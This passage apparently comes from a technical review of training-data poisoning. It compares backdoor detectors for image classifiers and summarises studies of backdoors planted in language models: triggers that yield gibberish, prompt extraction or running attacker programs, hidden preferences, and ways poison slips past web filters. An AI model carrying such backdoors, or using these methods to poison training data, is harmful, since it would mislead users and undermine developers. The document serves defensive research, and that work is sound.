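*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the spectral signature method to models of program code, where the tested attacks succeeded 100% of the time even at a poisoning rate of 1%.

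### Activation clustering

A poisoned network classifies a stickered stop sign as a speed limit for a different reason than it classifies a real speed-limit sign. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) assume in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that this difference is visible in the outputs of the network's last hidden layer. They reduce these outputs to ten numbers per image and divide each class into two clusters with the k-means algorithm, which assigns each image to the nearer of two centres.

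K-means produces two clusters even in a clean class, so the developer has to work out whether one of them is poisoned. Clean classes usually split fairly evenly, and 70/30 at worst, so a more uneven split is one sign of poisoning. A more reliable test is to retrain the network without one cluster and then use it to classify the images left out. If it assigns most of them to another class, the cluster is probably poisoned. Developers can also average the images in a cluster. In a test on traffic signs, the average of the poisoned cluster showed a stop sign with a sticky note.

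That test repeated the BadNets attack on cropped pictures of US signs. Activation clustering separated the poisoned images perfectly when they made up 15% or 33% of the class. It was almost perfect on handwritten digits and film reviews with 10% poison. But Chen, Carvalho and colleagues could not plant the traffic-sign backdoor with 10% or less of the class poisoned, so they have no detection results for version B's 2%.

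A rough calculation suggests that smaller groups of poisoned images are harder to find. K-means splits the data to minimize the variance within clusters. Cutting a bell-shaped cloud of clean images with standard deviation σ in half reduces the variance by about 0.64σ², while splitting off a poisoned fraction ε at distance d reduces it by about ε(1 − ε)d². Splitting off the poison therefore reduces the variance more only when d exceeds 2.2σ with 15% poison, or 5.7σ with 2%. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also reports that features separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10.

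The retraining test would fail to detect version C, the correctly labelled speed-limit signs with a sticker, even if all 100 images landed in one cluster. A network trained without those images would still classify them as speed-limit signs, so the developer would conclude that the cluster was legitimate.

### Deep k-NN

Some clean-label poison has unusual neighbours. In a feature-collision attack, the attacker slightly alters pictures of frogs until their features resemble those of a particular aeroplane. The pictures still look like frogs and are labelled "frog", but the images closest to them in feature space are aeroplanes. A network trained on them may classify that aeroplane as a frog.

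*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a defence that deletes an image if its label is not the most common one among its k nearest neighbours in feature space. If k is more than twice the number of poisoned images, the poisoned images cannot form a majority in any neighbourhood. A developer doesn't know how many images are poisoned, so the paper recommends a k between one and two times the size of the largest class.

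In tests on 16 sets of 50 feature-collision poisons in CIFAR-10, a poisoning rate of about 0.1%, Deep k-NN removed 799 of the 800 poisoned images and 0.6% of the clean ones. A filter based on distance from the class centre found only about half of the poisoned images. Deep k-NN was also tested against convex polytope, an attack that surrounds the target image with poisoned ones. In 102 training sets of 500 images, each containing five poisoned images, it found all the poison but removed 4.3% of the clean images.

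Road-sign data would need preparation first because the classes differ so much in size. With 5,000 speed-limit signs, k would be at least 5,000, but the dataset has only 1,000 stop signs. Most neighbours of a genuine stop sign would then be other signs, so the method might delete it. Peri and colleagues avoid this by copying images in the smaller classes until all classes are the same size.

Whether Deep k-NN flags version B depends on whether the network has learned the trigger, as with nearest-neighbour relabelling. Deep k-NN should not flag version C, whose nearest neighbours are other speed-limit signs with the same label.

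### STRIP

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, describe the detector that EASA gives as an example. It blends the image under test with N other images and measures how much the network's predictions vary, using the average entropy

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

where yₙᵢ is the probability of class i for the n-th blend. Suppose the network gives blends of a clean stop sign probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three classes. The entropy is then about 1.5. If a sticker makes it predict "speed limit" with a probability of 0.99 for every blend, the entropy falls to about 0.08. The assumption is that the trigger outweighs everything else in the picture.

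To set the threshold, the developer measures the entropy of clean images and chooses a value that only a small share of them, such as 1%, will fall below. On German traffic signs, STRIP detected all 2,000 triggered images with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. On handwritten digits with a small square as the trigger, it missed 1.85% of the triggered images at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It also worked on CIFAR-10 with a 90% transparent trigger.

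Gao and colleagues built STRIP to check inputs while a system is running, but a developer could also run it on the training images. STRIP doesn't use labels, so correct labels don't directly protect poisoned images from detection. It could therefore flag version C if the sticker dominates the predictions. But clean-label triggers are often weaker. Barni and colleagues often had to strengthen their wave pattern at test time, so the fainter pattern in their training images might not dominate a blended image.

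STRIP has more difficulty detecting triggers that work only on certain classes. In one test on CIFAR-10, a trigger succeeded on 98.2% of images from seven classes but on only 12% to 20% of images from two others. The entropies of clean and triggered images still differed, but a developer would need examples of triggered images to use that difference reliably. An attacker could make version B behave this way by adding stickered warning signs with correct labels, which would teach the network that the sticker matters only on stop signs.

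### Attacks that hide the difference

In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2023), Qi, Xie and colleagues tested the assumption behind spectral signatures and activation clustering that poisoned and clean images form separate groups in feature space. They designed attacks on CIFAR-10 that added the trigger to some additional images but kept their correct labels, so the trigger alone no longer determined the label in training. They also used weaker or partial triggers in training and the full trigger at test time. The backdoors still worked, but the poisoned images no longer separated clearly from the clean ones, and detectors that relied on this separation became unreliable.

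For version B, the equivalent would be to add stickered stop signs labelled "stop". These images may hinder the backdoor, as Manoj and Blum's theory suggests, but any backdoor that survived could be harder to find.

Clean-label attacks can also remove the separation between poisoned and clean samples. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images with correct labels and no visible trigger. Its test of the spectral signatures detector favoured the defender, who was assumed to know which class contained the 100 poisoned images. The detector flagged 135 images in that class. For most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images was poisoned, although 135 images chosen at random would have included about 15 poisoned ones on average. For one pair, the detector found almost half of the poisoned images.

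A third approach is to give every image a different trigger. In *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) used a network trained on clean data to calculate a faint pattern for each image and each target class. When they poisoned 1% of the training images and gave them wrong labels, the attack succeeded 98.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 85.5% on German traffic signs. Neither STRIP nor spectral signatures could clearly separate poisoned from clean images on any of four datasets. When the poisoned images kept their correct labels, the attack needed 10% of the data to reach a 92.2% success rate on CIFAR-10, and it reached only 39.8% on the traffic signs.

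Part of that success would have occurred without poisoning. In one CIFAR-10 test, similar patterns fooled an unpoisoned network 75.5% of the time and a poisoned one 96.5% of the time. Much of this attack would therefore still work even if a data check caught every poisoned sample. But the attacker has to calculate a pattern for the exact picture the network will receive, which is much harder on the road than attaching a sticker.

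These results agree with Abbasi and colleagues' general assessment that older cleaning tools work against reusable patches but are less effective against triggers that vary from image to image.

### SAGE and other recent detectors

In the standard set-up for CIFAR-10, SAGE, the 2026 method of Han and colleagues, compares images with 22 verified examples: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a different dataset converts all images into features. SAGE then estimates the probability that image i is poisoned:

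p̂ᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ·sᵢⱼ)·gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ·sᵢⱼ)

The sum runs over the verified images, where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between images i and j, gⱼ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image, and τ controls how much weight the closest matches get. If τ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.8 to both poisons, 0.7 to two clean images and 0.3 to the other 18, the estimate is 0.78. SAGE deletes the image because the estimate is at least 0.5.

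SAGE found nearly all of the 500 targeted clean-label poisons in CIFAR-10 and reduced the attack success rate to between 0% and 5%. Deep k-NN found only 19 to 219 on average, far fewer than Peri and colleagues' results would suggest. It still reduced the success rate to 20% or less, so a detector can weaken an attack without finding most of the poison. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger set with 200 classes, SAGE found 126 of 250 poisoned images and lowered the success rate from 30% to 10%.

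Han and colleagues also tested clean-label backdoors, which are closer to version C. They poisoned 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, or 1%. In the three "Wicked" attacks, the attacker chose the images of the target class that would be most effective to poison. The table shows attack success after each defence, and the last row shows the range of clean accuracy.

| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Confusion Training | FLARE |
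|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 4.3% | 12.4% | 9.9% | 4.5% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% | 89.2% | 89.6% | 80.7% | 7.0% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% | 93.8% | 56.1% | 56.8% | 10.2% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% | 93.8% | 76.1% | 76.1% | 7.2% |
| Clean accuracy | 94.5–95.2% | 92.8–94.9% | 90.2–94.7% | 90.5–94.3% | 91.5–94.8% | 45.9–55.1% |

SPECTRE is a refined version of spectral signatures. Confusion Training adds deliberately mislabelled clean images so that the network can fit little except the poison. FLARE, published in 2025, combines activations from all the network's layers. It stopped most of the attacks but deleted so much data that the resulting classifiers were nearly useless.

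Activation clustering worked very well against Narcissus but had almost no effect on the other three attacks, so success against one clean-label backdoor is weak evidence of success against another. SAGE offered the best compromise, but the backdoor still worked 27% to 46% of the time, which would be unacceptable in a car.

If an inspector had already found two yellow stickers for SAGE to use, searching the dataset for more of them might be simpler than using SAGE. SAGE is more useful when the changes are too small for people to see. Han and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack, and they suggest that attackers could evade the method by making the poisoned images less similar to each other.

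### False alarms at a low poisoning rate

When only one image in 1,000 is poisoned, even a small false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than detections. The table applies published rates to the running example's 100,000 images. It includes results from *DATAELIXIR* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2023), which uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to add noise to each image and then reconstruct it. If the network's prediction changes afterwards, the image may have contained a trigger.

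| Method and source | Poisoning rate tested | Poison found | Clean images flagged | False alarms in 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering (Zhou et al.) | 10% | 48.5% | 48.7% | about 48,700 |
| Spectral signatures (Zhou et al.) | 10% | 60.9% | 7.0% | about 7,000 |
| DataElixir (Zhou et al.) | 1–10% | 99.0% | 0.65% | about 650 |
| Deep k-NN (Peri et al.) | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.6% | about 600 |
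| Deep k-NN (Han et al.) | 1% | 4–44% | 0.4% | about 400 |
| SAGE (Han et al.) | 1% | 96–100% | 0.6–1.0% | about 550–1,000 |

The rows cover different attacks, so the table does not rank the detectors. Only the first Deep k-NN result used a poisoning rate as low as 0.1%, and that test involved targeted poison without a trigger. Activation clustering did no better than chance. Human reviewers could manage a few hundred false alarms, but 7,000 would be expensive to review.

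The test conditions may explain part of that last result. A 10% poisoning rate in CIFAR-10 means 5,000 images, the size of a whole class. If the attacker gives them all the same label, they are no longer a minority in that class, which violates an assumption of activation clustering.

A high detection rate can also be misleading when there are many poisoned samples. On Tiny ImageNet, spectral signatures found 94.5% of the 10,000 BadNets images with practically no false alarms, but the backdoor still succeeded 99.5% of the time because about 550 poisoned images remained.

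DataElixir's effectiveness depends on what its diffusion model was trained on. When Zhou and colleagues trained that model on images containing the same trigger as the poisoned data, the backdoor survived with a success rate of 99.8%. With an ordinary diffusion model, the method found 93% of the poisoned samples in a clean-label attack.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every detector needs an assumption about what poison looks like. Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, avoids that assumption by limiting how much influence any one image can have. A fixed rule assigns each training image to one of k partitions, based only on the image itself. The developer trains a separate classifier on each partition, and the classifiers vote on every new input.

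An inserted image enters only one partition, so it can change only one vote. Suppose there are 250 partitions, and 180 classifiers vote "stop" while 60 vote "speed limit". Each vote that moves from "stop" to "speed limit" narrows the gap of 120 by two. The prediction therefore stays "stop" after any 59 insertions, or 60 if ties go to "stop", whether the poison is clean-label or dirty-label. The running example has 100 inserted images, and to be safe against that many, the vote would have to be at least 226 to 24.

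The guarantee is weaker if the attacker edits existing images, because an edited image can move to another partition and change the training data of two classifiers. The same vote would then guarantee the result against only about 30 edits. The margin also differs between inputs, and may be smaller for a stop sign with a sticker than for a plain one.

The main drawback is lower accuracy. With 250 partitions, each classifier trains on 400 images, including about four stop signs and 20 speed-limit signs. Fewer partitions would make the classifiers more accurate, but each vote would count for more. A developer could start from a network trained on other data, but the guarantee would not cover poison in that data.

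With good provenance records, the developer could also put each supplier's images in a separate partition. A dishonest supplier could then change only one vote, however many images it delivered. This works only if there are enough suppliers to produce a clear majority and each one delivers enough images of every type of sign.

### Adding a detector to data verification

Most of these methods need a trained network, so a team can run them only after a first training run. The table gives approximate requirements for 100,000 images.

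| Method | What the developer needs | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | A network trained on the suspect data and an upper limit on the number of poisoned images | One pass over the data, then retraining |
| Activation clustering | A network trained on the suspect data | One pass, then retraining for each suspicious cluster |
| Deep k-NN | Features from a trustworthy network and balanced classes | About five billion comparisons between images |
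| STRIP | A network trained on the suspect data and some clean images | One million predictions with ten blends per image |
| SAGE | A few verified images, including at least some poison | About eight minutes for small images, after half an hour of training |
| DataElixir | A suitable diffusion model | About 75 million denoising steps |
| Deep Partition Aggregation | No trusted data | 250 classifiers to train and run |

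Spectral signatures and activation clustering are the easiest to add because the team will train a network anyway. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues released activation clustering in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which is free software. Reviewers could check the highest-scoring images or the averages of small clusters. VDC would be a useful second check for dirty-label poison like version B.

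STRIP can also run in the vehicle. In Gao and colleagues' tests, running it with ten blends took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction. But at a setting that wrongly rejects 1% of clean images, the vehicle would need a safe way to handle those rejections.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from networks that classify a whole image. Abbasi and colleagues warn that such defences do not automatically work for object detectors, which also have to locate the sign, and that standard benchmarks across tasks are lacking. A team could crop the training images to just the signs first, as Chen, Carvalho and colleagues did, but this would miss a trigger elsewhere in the scene.

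## Experiments on filtering and deduplicating language-model data

Language models learn mostly from unlabeled text. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Label checks therefore can't be used on this text, and the datasets are far too large for people to read. Developers instead rely on automatic filters, most of which they designed to remove accidental defects in web text.

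### How developers clean web text

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes FineWeb, an open dataset of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Its builders chose their text extraction, deduplication and filtering methods by training models on differently prepared data and comparing the results. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but it favours filters that improve ordinary performance, which many poisons leave unchanged.

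| Control | How it works | Accidental problem |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Limits on length, symbols and repetition | Malformed pages, spam, menus |
| Language filter | A classifier estimates the language | Text in unwanted languages |
| Quality classifier | A small model scores each document | Text of little value for training |
| Perplexity filter | Deletes text that a simple language model finds improbable | Garbled text |
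| Toxicity filter | A classifier looks for offensive or unsafe text | Abuse and other harmful content |
| Deduplication | Deletes copies and near-copies | Wasted training and memorised passages |

The quality classifier in *PLLuM* (2025), a project on Polish language models, learned from 2,520 documents that people had marked as high or low quality. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a Portuguese pipeline in which a large language model rated 700,000 documents for educational value and toxicity, and smaller models then learned to predict its ratings. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) includes factual accuracy among its scores, which is closer to a check for false claims than the ratings in the other two pipelines.

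These filters remove most of the documents they process. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a recent open pipeline in which the rules and other early filters removed 84.6% of the documents. Deduplication then removed 75% of the remainder, leaving 9.7 billion documents, about 4% of the original pool.

MinHash is the usual method for finding near-duplicates. A program breaks each document into overlapping sequences of, say, seven words. The similarity of two documents with sets of sequences A and B is

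J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take too long. MinHash therefore converts each sequence into a seemingly random number and keeps only the smallest number for each document. The probability that two documents have the same smallest number is J. The program repeats this with different conversions and arranges the results in b groups of r numbers. It treats two documents as likely duplicates if all the numbers match in at least one group, which happens with probability

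1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ

With 14 groups of eight, the program finds 92% of pairs with a similarity of 0.8 but only 5% of pairs with a similarity of 0.5.

An attacker who publishes 250 copies of one page would gain little, because deduplication would keep only one. But if the attacker places the same 38-word comment on two otherwise different pages of 1,000 words each, the pages share only 32 of 1,956 sequences, so J is 0.016 and MinHash keeps both. The Olmo 3 pipeline also deletes repeated passages inside documents, which might remove the comment if it is long enough. Rewording each copy would probably prevent that.

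### The 250-document backdoor

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested how the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a simple backdoor changes with model and dataset size. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. For each configuration, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

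A poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured the result by perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln pₜ)

Here T is the number of tokens and pₜ is the probability a language model gives to token t. Gibberish has higher perplexity than ordinary text. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

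The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. With 50 to 90 poisoned samples, one backdoor attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. This agrees with Manoj and Blum's theory for simpler classifiers.

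Gibberish is easy to teach a model and easy to notice, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether subtler behaviours need more documents. They also leave open whether the pretraining backdoors would survive realistic later training. In a separate test on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, they planted a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, and fine-tuning on examples with English answers reduced its success rate almost to zero. They put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, so the experiments do not show how many of the 250 would have passed an ordinary web filter.

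### Why a percentage limit fails

Suppose a quality requirement allows a share τ of a dataset's N documents to be bad, and a backdoor needs k poisoned documents. The requirement leaves room for the backdoor whenever

τN ≥ k

In any dataset of at least 250,000 documents, a 0.1% limit on bad documents would allow the 250 that an attacker needs. In a dataset the size of Olmo 3's deduplicated web corpus, the same limit would allow 9.7 million, almost 39,000 times as many. To exclude 250 bad documents from a dataset that size, the limit would have to be below 0.0000026%, and it would have to fall further as the dataset grew.

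Nobody could verify such a limit by inspection, because a reviewer would have to read about 116 million randomly chosen documents for a 95% chance of seeing even one of the 250. These figures extrapolate the result of Souly and colleagues to a much larger dataset than they tested, so an attack might need more than 250 documents. Even if it needed 100 times as many, the 0.1% limit would still be far too loose.

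It makes more sense to estimate how many poisoned documents could get through. For 250 to remain, an attacker must supply 2,500 if a filter removes 90% of the attacker's documents, or 25,000 if it removes 99%. An imperfect filter can therefore make an attack much harder.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that pretraining is surprisingly resilient to low-quality data. This finding might encourage developers to loosen their filters, but it can mislead them about poisoning because ordinary low-quality data resembles the scattered errors in version A of the running example, not coordinated poison.

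### Poison that survives later training

A pretraining backdoor matters less if later training removes it. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to test this by pretraining models from scratch. The researchers pretrained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then fine-tuned them on clean examples of good answers and on comparisons between better and worse answers.

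They tried four attacks:

- **Denial of service:** the model produces gibberish after a trigger. This survived, and some models produced gibberish for up to 100% of triggered prompts. It also survived when only 0.001% of the tokens were poison.
- **Context extraction:** the model repeats its instructions, which may be confidential, after a trigger. This survived, and in models with more than 1 billion parameters it worked better than a hand-written request for the same information.
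- **Belief manipulation:** the model prefers one product to another or gives a wrong fact. This survived and needed no trigger, so it could affect any user who asked about the topic.
- **Jailbreaking:** the model answers harmful requests after a trigger. This did not measurably survive, although the trigger still made some answers incoherent.

Without the trigger, the models with the denial-of-service backdoor produced gibberish no more often than clean models.

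Newer experiments have planted more dangerous behaviour. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. They poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens from FineWeb and kept all later training clean. The backdoor made the models download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

They compared two kinds of poison: text imitating conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, and ordinary-looking technical prose stating the link between the trigger and the command. The table shows results for the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, after all training. An attack counted as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts worked, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower.

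| Trigger | Poison as conversations | Poison as prose |
|---|---|---|
| Rare string of characters | 0.0% | 10.5% |
| File path containing a company's name | 3.2% | 92.7% |

Prose was more effective, and Hu and colleagues argue that it is also likely to be harder to filter because it lacks the markers of a chat transcript. They added the poison after FineWeb's filtering, so they did not test this.

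The results also show that 250 poisoned documents are not enough for every backdoor, so a developer can't assume that the number for one applies to another. With the rare trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents, the attack worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. The main experiments used about 500,000 documents.

### Medical misinformation

False medical claims can do harm without any trigger. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 50,000 false articles in the style of medical research for less than $100. They mixed such articles into the training data of models with 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters. In the main experiments on the smaller models, the articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the tokens.

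They also tried much lower poisoning rates. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of the field, poisoning 0.001% of the training data increased harmful completions by 4.8% but did not change scores on standard benchmarks, which included questions from medical licensing examinations. The scores probably stayed the same because such tests cover medicine broadly, while the false articles concerned particular treatments and conditions, so a model could learn something false about one vaccine and still answer nearly all the questions correctly.

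Checking the model's answers worked much better. Alber and colleagues compared them with a knowledge graph, a database of medical facts stored as triplets such as (drug, treats, disease). Another language model extracted triplets from each answer, and a program flagged the answer if any triplet had no match among the 416,302 in the graph. According to the review, the check caught 91.9% of harmful passages (its recall), and 81.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (its precision).

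Developers could try the same check on training documents, but these figures do not measure how well it would work there, because Alber and colleagues checked what the models wrote after the misinformation had entered the training data. A new medical finding would not be in the graph, so a strict filter might delete recent research along with the false articles. The choice of graph also makes a large difference, since a second graph, based on a widely used medical vocabulary, recognised only about 11% of the true, harmless relationships.

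### Whether the filters would have removed the poison

Unlike the pretraining experiments above, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested the usual web filters on the poison. The researchers took archived web pages with reader comments, replaced the comments with short questions and answers containing the attacker's message, and ran the pages through the filters for Dolma 3, the dataset used to train Olmo 3.

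Of the poisoned pages on which the message survived text extraction, 28.8% passed the rules. The language filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1% of what was left. Together, this gives

0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 5.5%

The filters removed more than 94% of the poisoned pages, so an attacker would need about 18 such pages for each one that remained. That is a real obstacle, but the filters also removed 92.8% of the pages with their original comments, so filtering hardly lowered the poisoned share of these pages. Removing near-duplicate documents made no difference.

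One comment that passed claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia, and its page's quality score was about 300 times the minimum. This single example illustrates that a quality classifier can accept fluent text even when it is false. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise the comments over several rounds to improve their chances of passing, but this had no significant effect, possibly because the filters score the whole page, most of which the attacker did not write.

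Developers sometimes use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this on the four attacks of Zhang and colleagues, and it removed most of the artificial-looking poison. Random characters remained in 1.2% of the documents and repeated instructions in 1.0%. In the jailbreaking documents, the trigger remained in 6.7%, but the harmful content remained in 70.0%. False preferences for one product or company remained in 65.3%, since a faithful paraphrase preserves a false claim.

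The next table extends this to the other filters. Only the last row comes from a direct test. The other rows are inferences from how the filters work.

| Control | Gibberish after a trigger | Harmful answers after a trigger | False claims | Trigger rule in prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Probably removes some | Unlikely to remove | Unlikely to remove | Unlikely to remove |
| Quality classifier | Probably removes some | Uncertain | Unlikely to remove if well written | Unlikely to remove |
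| Perplexity filter | Probably removes on short pages | Unlikely to remove | Unlikely to remove | Unlikely to remove |
| Toxicity filter | Unlikely to remove | Probably removes some | Unlikely to remove | Unlikely to remove |
| Near-duplicate removal | Only near-copies | Only near-copies | Only near-copies | Only near-copies |
| Rewriting (tested) | 1.2% survived | Trigger survived in 6.7% | 65.3% survived | Not tested |

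Zhang and colleagues similarly expect perplexity filters to catch some denial-of-service poison and toxicity filters to catch some jailbreaking examples, but they expect most filters to miss context extraction and belief manipulation. They also point out that the builders of an earlier Olmo dataset did not filter Wikipedia for toxicity, so harmful text there would have avoided that check.

A perplexity filter would probably catch the poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used. Suppose a simple language model gives ordinary tokens a typical probability of 1 in 50 and random tokens 1 in 100,000. A document with 400 ordinary and 600 random tokens has a perplexity of about 4,800, far above the 50 of ordinary text. But if the same 600 random tokens are on a page with 20,000 ordinary ones, the page's perplexity is only 62. A filter that scores each paragraph separately would avoid this problem,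 but it would raise more false alarms on tables, formulas and program code.

A poisoned document that passes the filters may also have little lasting effect. Graf and colleagues trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a competitor. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the largest model's preference for the favoured company rose by 19 percentage points. After fine-tuning on clean data, it differed from an unpoisoned model by 2.6 points. The larger models lost more of the effect than the smaller ones, whereas Hu and colleagues found that their backdoor grew stronger as model size increased. The two studies used different behaviours and different later training, so model size alone does not predict whether the effect of poisoning will last.

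### Traits hidden in harmless text

Content filters have even less evidence to detect when no single document contains the attacker's message. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered an effect called subliminal learning, which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises. In one example, they instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on those numbers. The student sometimes showed a preference for cats too, although its training data never mentioned them.

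A filter that searches for words about cats would find nothing. The rules for web pages would probably delete the number sequences for containing too few letters, but they would just as readily delete sequences from a teacher that wasn't obsessed with cats. Developers would also have little reason to apply those rules to a fine-tuning dataset that was supposed to contain numbers.

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect almost disappeared when the teacher was GPT-4o and the student was Qwen, a model from a different family. The title of the 2026 paper also attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters. An attacker who does not know which model a developer will train might therefore have little use for the original method.

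In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) got a related attack to work across model families. They instructed a teacher model to give short answers to ordinary requests while feeling positive about a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. They then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target, and every answer in which another language model detected positive feeling towards it. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise. One, for example, just converted 15 degrees Celsius to 59 degrees Fahrenheit.

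Students trained on these answers still came to favour the target in nearly all combinations of teacher, student and target. The researchers then tested data-level defences, some of which had unrealistic advantages. For example, they gave one language-model judge the target and an exact description of how the attack worked.

The defences worked reasonably well against cruder poison. This table shows the share of poisoned samples that each defence flagged. An "informed" defence was given information about the attack in advance or a clean version of the data.

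| Poison | Word-frequency filter | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Visible trigger word | 100% | 100% |
| Facts hinting at a Hitler persona (informed) | 100% | 100% |
| Answers about Israeli dishes (informed) | 0% | 100% |
| Phantom Transfer, four targets (informed) | 4.3–5.4% | 1.4–5.8% |

On comparable clean data, the uninformed versions of these filters flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of the samples. The detection rates for Phantom Transfer are therefore no better than these false-alarm rates.

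Draganov and colleagues also trained models on the filtered data. The next table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target when asked, for example, for its favourite religion, leader or country.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Informed judge | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
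| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on known poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from the informed judge and paraphrasing marginal, which seems too harsh on paraphrasing. It cut the rate by more than half for three of the four targets in this model, though it failed for the United Kingdom and did less for the full-size GPT-4.1. The classifier stopped the Stalin attack completely, but it was trained on poison for the same four targets, which a real defender would not have. No defence worked reliably. The paper counts eleven defences, but one of them, random deletion, was only a control.

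Limiting the percentage of data from any one source would make more sense against this attack than against the 250-document backdoor. Draganov and colleagues found that the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned samples rather than their number. Using 2,000 poisoned samples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Most of their datasets were entirely poisoned, and a version with a trigger used 50% poisoned data. The attacker therefore has to supply much of a fine-tuning dataset, as a contractor or the provider of a teacher model might. A limit on each source could weaken the attack even if nobody can identify a poisoned sample.

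Testing the finished model helped in some cases. When the researchers asked models directly about their preferences, another language model flagged a problem in 100% of tests on one poisoned model and 30% of tests on a clean one. The same questions worked much less well on models whose preference appeared only after a trigger. The researchers did not formally test whether people reading the dataset would notice patterns that the automatic filters missed.

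## Observations of live datasets and reported incidents

Most of the experiments above begin with the poison already in the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider could put it there. They studied ten image datasets and Wikipedia as developers download them, and found two cheap ways to do it.

### Expired domains behind image links

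Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because distributing the images would cost too much or raise privacy and copyright problems. Developers download the images from the original websites. If a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put different images at the old addresses. Developers who download the dataset later receive the new images, even if the maintainers carefully checked the original ones.

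In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in the ten datasets and checked which expired ones were for sale. The table shows some of the results.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
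| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.1 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |

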